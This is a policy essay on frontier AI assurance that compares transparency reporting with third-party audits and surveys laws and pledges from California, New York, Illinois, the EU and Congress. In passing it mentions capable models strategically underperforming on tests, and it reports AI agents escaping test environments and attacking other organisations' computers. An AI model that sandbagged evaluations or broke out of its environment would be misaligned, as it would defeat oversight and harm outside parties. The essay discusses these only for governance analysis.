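# Third-party audits and transparency reporting as assurance for frontier AI

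## What disclosure, evaluation and audit are

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Models this capable might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, so these companies have published safety frameworks that state which severe risks they track, how they test for them and what they will do if the risks appear. Twelve companies had such a framework in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025). Developers also publish reports on individual models and, when something goes wrong, incident notices.

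People in AI governance disagree about how far outsiders should rely on the documents AI companies publish. Some think publication can be enough without compulsory audits. Others want independent auditors with access to confidential information to check the companies regularly. Some critics expect auditors whom the companies choose and pay to give the public false reassurance.

The disagreement stems from an imbalance of knowledge. The developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran, which results it left out of the report and where its safeguards have failed. A customer, an insurer or a legislator knows only what the developer chooses to tell them and what they can find out by using the product. Homewood and colleagues point out that the gap also exists within the company, where directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may not know whether the staff in charge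 of the framework follow it.

### The terms

Transparency reporting is the practice of a developer writing its own safety information and publishing it or filing it with an authority, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing frontier AI companies, uses "transparency" more narrowly to mean full publication, which excludes confidential filings with a regulator. Under either definition, readers must rely on the developer's own account.

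An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. The developer, a government institute or any subscriber can run one. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. It doesn't require an evaluation, since someone can confirm that a company ran a test in March by reading the logs. An evaluation can also be run on a model that nobody has made claims about. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both.

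In an audit, a qualified outside party uses non-public evidence to examine systematically whether stated claims are true or whether a company meets a standard. The auditor may use evaluations as evidence, either by running new ones or by repeating a sample of the developer's own, but test scores alone are not an audit. An audit is supposed to produce assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true, for someone who cannot check it personally.

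In practice, people use "audit" far more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered lacked an external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents specified no auditor role, and more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals that nobody had carried out. The review concluded that this work looks more like evaluation than formal auditing. Homewood and colleagues avoid the problem by calling their proposal a "review", on the grounds that audits tend to follow more formal procedures and give a higher level of assurance.

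### Three parties and two levels of confidence

Accountants have a more settled vocabulary. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (AUASB, 2017) is the Australian standards board's adaptation of the international standard for checking claims about matters other than past accounts, and it is a reasonable guide to the parts of an AI audit. It names a responsible party, who answers for the matter being examined; an assurance practitioner, who gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion; and the intended users, who will rely on that conclusion. For frontier AI, these are the company, the auditor and the reader.

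Of the three parties, the reader is the easiest to forget. The AUASB standard doesn't cover consulting or work in which the practitioner carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the findings. A lot of outside testing of AI models seems closer to the second arrangement. A specialist runs a set of tests, hands over the results, and leaves the developer to say what they mean. The company may learn a great deal, but the public gets no conclusion from anyone other than the company. The standard calls whoever hires the practitioner the "engaging party", so a developer that hires its own auditor fills two of the roles.

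An auditor also needs criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the claim. A departure from the criteria is a misstatement, and the AUASB definition covers unintentional misstatements and omissions as well as lies.

ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, written for members of the English and Welsh accountancy institute, explains the two levels of assurance that accountants offer. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion that management's claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner runs fewer or different tests, or takes smaller samples, and can report only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement. Some risk of error remains at both levels.

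Auditors give limited assurance when they review a listed company's half-year accounts, mostly by questioning management and comparing the figures with earlier ones. ICAEW explains that such light work can be enough because the same auditor has usually examined the annual accounts and already knows the company's controls, and because double-entry bookkeeping constrains the numbers. Without that background, the same questions provide much less assurance, as in ICAEW's example of a carbon footprint that one employee has worked out on a spreadsheet. A developer's claims about the safety of a new model are surely closer to the spreadsheet than to the half-year accounts, so limited assurance about them may be weaker than the accounting term suggests. Brundage and colleagues extend the two levels of assurance into a four-level scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels.

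### What an auditor might be asked to decide

Passing an audit can mean different things, depending on what the auditor examined. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether the company did what it said it would do, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are good enough to deal with the risk. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a separate question.

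A recent change at Anthropic shows how audits of compliance and adequacy can reach different conclusions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company rewrote its threshold for models that could contribute to novel weapons. The old wording covered AI that can "significantly help" the people who might build them, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states that its models may give significant uplift to such people but do not meet the new threshold. If that is accurate, an auditor checking compliance with the new text would have nothing to object to. An auditor of adequacy would ask whether the new threshold is in the right place and whether the precautions below it suffice.

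An auditor can supply facts to help decide whether the public should live with the remaining risk, but it is hard to see why the auditor's view of how much danger is tolerable should settle the matter. Developers have no agreed measure of tolerable risk either. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers define acceptable risk partly by comparison with what their competitors have already released.

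Compliance is the easiest of these to check and the easiest to game, because the company writes the promise. A developer that claims only to have thought about safety before a release will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues raise this case, which is why they want auditors to check the company against outside standards as well as its own claims.

### One claim about biological weapons

A developer might state that it tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons and that its safeguards work. Real statements are similar. Anthropic switched on additional protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because, after testing, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. These safeguards are largely classifiers, which are automated filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

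Readers of a published statement learn what the company claims and perhaps how it reached the claim. They can learn a lot if the report is detailed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment, based only on public evidence, of whether an Anthropic model could replace the rare expertise behind a novel chemical or biological weapon. It notes that the company's judgement might rest on fewer than ten human experts, with only three on chemical weapons. It also estimates that the human participants in one automated comparison had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test could understate what the model can do. The review still agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, as far as the public evidence goes, and calls for third parties to verify it.

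"As far as the public evidence went" is a large qualification, though. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that benchmarks, meaning sets of closed questions marked by a computer, were the only published biological tests whose results an outsider could clearly interpret. For the other kinds, developers gave too little information to work out what a given performance corresponds to. Anthropic also redacted an entire appendix of its February 2026 risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately encouraged by the August report that followed, but presumed that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the report itself. Published statements also go out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained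 a model's biology filter after launch so that it would block fewer harmless requests.

An outside tester can gather evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word by opening an account and sending the public product several hundred dangerous requests. If the model provides a usable protocol, that is strong evidence against the claim that the safeguards work. If the product refuses every time, the result covers only those requests and the product as it was that week. It also doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer, which is why auditors ask for versions of a model with minimal safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use or give selected customers a less restricted version, and tests of the public product cover neither. They also expect more capable systems to be more likely to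 underperform strategically on tests.

An auditor with internal records can check the claim itself. The records might include the test prompts and scoring rules, logs of the model's answers, emails in which managers approved the release, and past incident reports. The auditor can then check whether the company tested the version it later released, whether staff dropped unwelcome results, and which routes to the model bypass the filter. Some outsiders now get such material. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it gives assessors saved versions of models, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, and lets them talk with the responsible staff.

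Routes around the filter have existed in practice. The Next Web reported that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But its February report, published while the gap was open, did not account for those platforms, and the company has since revised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

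A reader of the February report could not have known this, and someone testing the public product would have been testing a different route. An auditor might have found the failure, but it was Anthropic that brought it to light. An auditor who accepted the company's own list of platforms would have repeated the omission, with no logs of blocked traffic to raise suspicion. Internal access helps only if the auditor may also ask where else the model runs and then checks the answer.

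### Why publication and audit go together

Publishing and auditing are complementary. An auditor needs claims to check, and Brundage and colleagues describe public disclosure as the baseline on which auditing builds. They would have auditors publish at least a summary or a redacted report, and give the full text to the board and, in some cases, the regulator. Homewood and colleagues consider a wider range of options, including no disclosure at all. Under their "minimalist" option, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place, which tells an outside reader very little because it doesn't reveal what the reviewer found. Campaigners for openness may also want audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models* calls independent auditors a critical part of the safeguards and compares them to accounting firms.

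Audits are particularly useful when publishing information would do damage. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access of an employee, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. In return, METR publishes its evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thought them justified. However, organisations at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval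 before they publish findings.

An earlier METR review illustrates what readers can gain when the check itself is public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and development, and released two documents, one on the text it first received and one on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix sets out the differences, a comparison readers could not have got from Anthropic's final text alone.

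People in this debate disagree about how much more a checked statement is worth than an unchecked one, and whether the difference justifies making checks compulsory. Hardly any of them argue for less publication.

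## What laws and company pledges require

As of December 2026, no law in force requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, but it takes effect in 2028. A bill in Congress and recommendations to California's legislature would go further. Six technology companies have told the White House that they will voluntarily accept outside auditors. The rules now in force mostly require developers to publish certain information and report certain incidents.

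### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo safety audits by outside monitors. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise, "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control".

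SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and each model's report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third parties could comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

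Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). According to CalMatters, the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", meaning harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That probably excludes the best-known AI incidents of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

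When it was introduced in 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent to the Illinois audit in either California's or New York's law.

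### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the annual audit as the significant addition. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers amended the audit clause to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who may act as auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, and they moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

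The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A company below the revenue threshold with an equally capable model would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but would not need an auditor.

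The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement identifying themselves and their owners, and all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to be audited begin on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to comply. The developer must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first published audit report could come well after January 2028.

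The auditor examines compliance only with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires the developer to implement and comply with its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the company ran the assessments and applied the safeguards it promised. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit probably also covers whether the company's public claims are true. Other sections cover incident reports to the state and whistleblower protections. An auditor would look at incidents only because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

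The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviation, and includes any recommendations. The auditor also assesses internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them the authority to do so. The auditor must list the personnel involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

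The audit covers compliance, and no clause directs the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are in the right place or its safeguards are strong enough. The closest provision requires the framework to describe how the developer itself reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before a release, and an auditor can confirm that this review took place. The auditor's recommendations are also about how to ensure compliance. The assessment of internal controls gives the auditor a little more room, since an auditor might report that nobody in the company has the authority to stop a release. But a developer could loosen a threshold, publish its justification within 30 days as the Act requires, and pass the next audit.

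The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, and it doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or only limited assurance, leaving much for the first few auditors and the attorney general to decide.

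The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. But to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for details of a weapons test, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare a claim made in March with a log from September.

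Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. If the two authorities ask to see the report, their access is also subject to the permitted redactions, so the Illinois Act guarantees the complete findings only to the developer, which pays for the audit. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

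Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The emergency management agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. For more serious violations, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These violations include skipping the audit and failing to comply with the company's own framework, so an unfavourable audit could lead to a fine for the conduct it describes. The audit duty covers only companies with annual revenues of at least $500 million. The maximum first fine is therefore at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and a company worried only about the fine might find paying it cheaper than delaying a model.

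### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce what it calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own handling of risk. It contrasts all three with the independent verification in Illinois. That describes the Act itself fairly, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can voluntarily sign and use to show that they comply with the Act, includes outside testing.

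Signatories to the code's chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the external tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the company has looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception will apply more often if good evaluators become scarcer.

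The company sends the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, or explains why it relied on an exception, as part of a wider report on the model. The public may see only a summary. Under the code, the outside evaluators test the model but don't have to check whether the company kept its other commitments. The AI Office checks that, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is a far bigger threat than anything in the American state laws.

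### California returns to audits

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but it doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. Newsom signed two laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. These laws could still help a developer that wants a credible auditor, or support a later law that makes audits compulsory and relies on a list of qualified auditors.

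Newsom moved towards such a law on 18 September 2026 with Executive Order N-9-26. CalMatters links the order to the escapes and cyberattacks by AI agents, and notes that it revives parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order told state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require external safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 already makes them publish. It also asked for ways to require an emergency shutdown mechanism and to extend incident reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents, and it put SB 813 and AB 1405 on a faster timetable.

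The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom presented it on 18 November. Its central proposal is that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and that developers undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, conduct ongoing assessments and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

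Unlike in Illinois, a Californian verifier would measure the company against a standard the company did not write, and the regulator would see the full results. Much would depend on how demanding the standards were, and the state has yet to write them. The report also recommends that the state be able to revoke a verifier's licence for lack of independence or expertise, and that it consider assigning verifiers itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals: a 48-hour rather than 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents, protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, and disclosure of how much computing power a company uses to automate AI development.

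Officials could also order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

None of this is binding. California's legislators return on 7 December 2026, and any bill they pass will probably go to governor-elect Xavier Becerra instead of Newsom.

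### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold as Illinois, 10²⁶ operations. According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical incidents to a federal under secretary. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

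The same under secretary would license independent verification organisations to assess "very large" frontier developers, a narrower group with higher revenues and development spending. According to BillTrack50's summary, these assessments are meant to ensure that the companies' frameworks adequately mitigate catastrophic risks, a test of adequacy that Illinois left out. Fathom, which supports independent verification, likes the combination of one public standard, competing verifiers who can improve their methods, and a government that can withdraw a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

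The bill has support from companies and advocates of regulation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo on the negotiations. He named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as measures on which the positions of large developers and safety advocates already overlap.

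The harder dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalised. Illinois's audit requirement could then have ended before any audit took place. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later, she had not published the full text.

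Deciding which law is "more protective" won't be simple. A federal assessment would address a harder question than the Illinois audit, but Illinois would cover companies too small for the federal verifiers and guarantee the public a redacted report. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law on incident reporting and catastrophic risk, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company above the Illinois threshold but below the federal one would presumably still need an Illinois auditor.

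LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had still passed no comprehensive law by 2 December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

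They would do so in a Congress where Democrats are expected to have majorities in both chambers, though the direction of AI legislation is unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who may now chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits to check that developers meet federal safeguards before they release models. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan as a framework, so it is further from becoming law than H.R. 9925.

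State laws face pressure from the executive branch too. President Trump's December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the order and the administration's later actions are not statutes, and that Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had ruled on the suits against it. The Illinois audit requirement is therefore law, but it could change before January 2028.

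### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that chose a lenient auditor, or never hired one, would face no penalty under the accord.

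Companies have also made individual commitments, such as the agreement that gives METR's researchers near-employee access to Anthropic. A pledge can take effect sooner than a law and, as in that case, can allow more access than any legislature has required, but a company can withdraw it more easily. The table compares the main duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Status | Measure | Publication | Incident reports | Outside check | Penalty |
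|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | California SB 53 | Framework and model reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| In force; code voluntary | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, by severity | External evaluators, with two exceptions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
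| Enacted, from January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Framework and model reports | 72 hours | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enacted, from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Model reports; framework and redacted audit report from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Annual compliance audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enacted; state is setting up the schemes | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No new duty on developers | No new duty on developers | Rules for auditors; no duty to hire one | No penalty for not hiring an auditor |
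| Bill | Federal FRONTIER Act | Framework and model reports | To a federal under secretary | Licensed verifiers assess adequacy at the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Recommendation | California report of November 2026 | State transparency standards | 48 hours | Licensed verifiers test against state standards | For legislators to decide |
| Pledge | White House Accord | Not a legal duty | Not a legal duty | External auditor | None |

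## The case for transparency without mandatory audits

Technology trade groups criticized the audit clause of Illinois's SB 315 most heavily. They and some policy researchers think a law can reasonably require the largest developers to publish safety information and punish them for lying in it, but should not, at least for now, force them to hire an auditor.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) is the fullest statement of this position. Its proposed law would cover only the largest developers, for example those with annual revenue of around $100 million or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Each would have to publish a safety framework and certify its compliance. With each new model, it would also have to publish a system card summarising the tests, results and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal, but the law would not require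 anyone outside the company to check it. Anthropic called these measures "interim steps" while others worked out standards and evaluation methods, which might take "months to years".

Anthropic no longer thinks transparency without mandatory audits is enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, states that "self-assessment is not enough" (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would require the largest developers to regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. This requirement would begin within six months of a law's enactment, although Anthropic admits that a mature supply of evaluators does not yet exist. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also testified in favour of SB 315. Anthropic's change of mind doesn't refute its earlier arguments, which others still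 defend.

### Opposed, or only too early?

Almost none of these defenders rule out mandatory audits permanently. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill and called the audits "premature". It wanted Illinois to first determine whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether the state should license them. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) asked legislators to wait until California and New York had put their own laws into practice and someone had evaluated the results.

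NetChoice, another trade group, hardened its position within a week. In testimony on 26 May, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked a House committee to remove the audit clause or delay audits until a study had shown that the auditors and standards existed. In a letter to the governor on 2 June, Bos no longer proposed a study and asked him to veto the bill or strike the clause. The letter comes close to outright opposition, and in it Bos denies that the complaint is merely that "the market needs time to develop". Yet most of the letter's reasons concern a lack of auditors and standards, which could develop with time.

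The difference matters because anyone who says "too early" should be able to say when the time would be right. CCIA's four conditions are specific enough to test, and California's new laws on verification organisations and auditor registration are an attempt to meet some of them. If such schemes succeed and CCIA still objects, its opposition will seem less about timing. There is already some reason to doubt that timing is the issue, because CCIA recommended Connecticut's approach to Illinois as a model a month after it had, according to Broadband Breakfast, asked Connecticut's governor to veto the same law. That law is broad, so CCIA may have liked the part about studying verification and disliked the rest.

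Policy researcher John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. His position leaves room for audits later. The International Center for Law & Economics argues on economic grounds that regulators who know little about a technology's risks and benefits often write prescriptive rules that cost more than they are worth, so waiting for better information has value.

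Others favour private arrangements. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes government licensing of AI models because it would concentrate too much power in one body. But he also rejects laissez-faire and supports outside checks, with private organisations doing much of the verification of safety claims.

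### Many readers instead of one auditor

Anyone, including rival developers, academics and journalists, can check a published report for mistakes and argue about them in public. An auditor is one firm with one set of methods, and if it misses something, other people may not look because they assume the auditor already has. Anthropic's 2025 proposal adds that publication lets people compare companies and gives legislators evidence about whether they need to do more.

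Outside critics find problems, as the review of Claude Mythos 5.1 did using only public evidence. But however many people read a report, they cannot spot a bad result that the company left out or a way of accessing the model that it forgot to mention.

In its 2026 framework, Anthropic proposes that a reader of the public risk report should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information. If developers met this demanding standard, an auditor would have little to add, but only someone with all the information can tell whether a report meets it. Anthropic therefore asks the independent evaluator to judge whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the report gave enough information.

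An auditor needn't reduce the number of critics, since one who publishes findings gives critics more to work with. How many serious errors critics miss when they have only the company's text is an empirical question.

### When silence is bad news

Economists also argue for relying on disclosure because a company may voluntarily reveal even bad results, through a process they call "unravelling". Two versions of this argument were published in 1981, in Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

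Suppose that developers test what share of dangerous requests their safeguards block, and that the result is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. Readers know that every developer has a result, and they can verify any published figure. If nobody published, readers would assume the average, 60, so developers with 80 or 100 would gain by publishing. Once they do, a silent developer must have 20, 40 or 60, and readers lower their estimate to 40. Developers with 60 then gain by publishing too. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so developers with 40 also publish. Only developers with 20 stay silent, and readers can infer their result from their silence.

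If frontier AI worked like this, readers would learn every result without auditors visiting any developer. But the argument depends on several conditions.

Readers must know that the company has the information. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* in 1985. Take 100 developers, of which 50 never ran the test and the other 50 divide evenly among the five results. Readers expect the untested safeguards to be average, at 60. If the ten developers with 20 and the ten with 40 also stay silent, the average for all 70 silent developers is:

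(50 × 60 + 10 × 20 + 10 × 40) ÷ 70 ≈ 51

A developer with 40 does better by hiding in this group than by publishing. Developers with 60 or more still publish, but developers in the worst two groups can now pass for companies that never ran the test.

Frontier AI often resembles Dye's case, because outsiders may not know whether a developer ran a particular test or monitored a particular platform. When Anthropic's February 2026 report left out the platforms where its biological filters were not running, readers had no reason to treat the omission as bad news. A law can partly fix this by requiring the tests. Anthropic's 2026 framework would make developers test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Readers would then know that those results existed, but they still wouldn't know whether developers had results on anything else.

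Publishing must also do the developer little harm. Suppose the details would help competitors or attackers, and this harm is equivalent to losing 15 points. The developer with 40 will then stay silent, because publishing would raise readers' estimate by only 10 points, from 30 to 40. Robert Verrecchia analysed this kind of harm in *Discretionary Disclosure* in 1983. It makes silence ambiguous, because some silent companies are protecting a secret and others are hiding a poor result.

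The argument fails completely when readers can't verify the claims and lying carries no penalty. The developer with 20 can then announce 100. Readers learn to ignore everyone's figures, and a developer whose safeguards block everything can't prove it. Milgrom's version also requires readers to agree on which news is better, which is hard when each developer chooses its own tests.

If these conditions all held, the law wouldn't need to require publication, so anyone who wants compulsory transparency already accepts that unravelling is incomplete. An auditor could also provide the verification that unravelling requires. A developer with good results could hire one voluntarily, and readers could draw their own conclusions about developers that didn't. Unravelling is therefore an argument against requiring audits, though it gives developers a fairly good reason to buy them. Evidence about disclosure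 is needed to show whether customers, investors and legislators punish silence.

### Lies, and the employees who know about them

A ban on false statements would give readers more reason to trust claims they cannot check. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, a developer that falsely certified its own compliance would break the law, and existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reported it. This would place very little burden on an honest company. Employees may already know what an auditor would spend weeks trying to discover. In California, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees.

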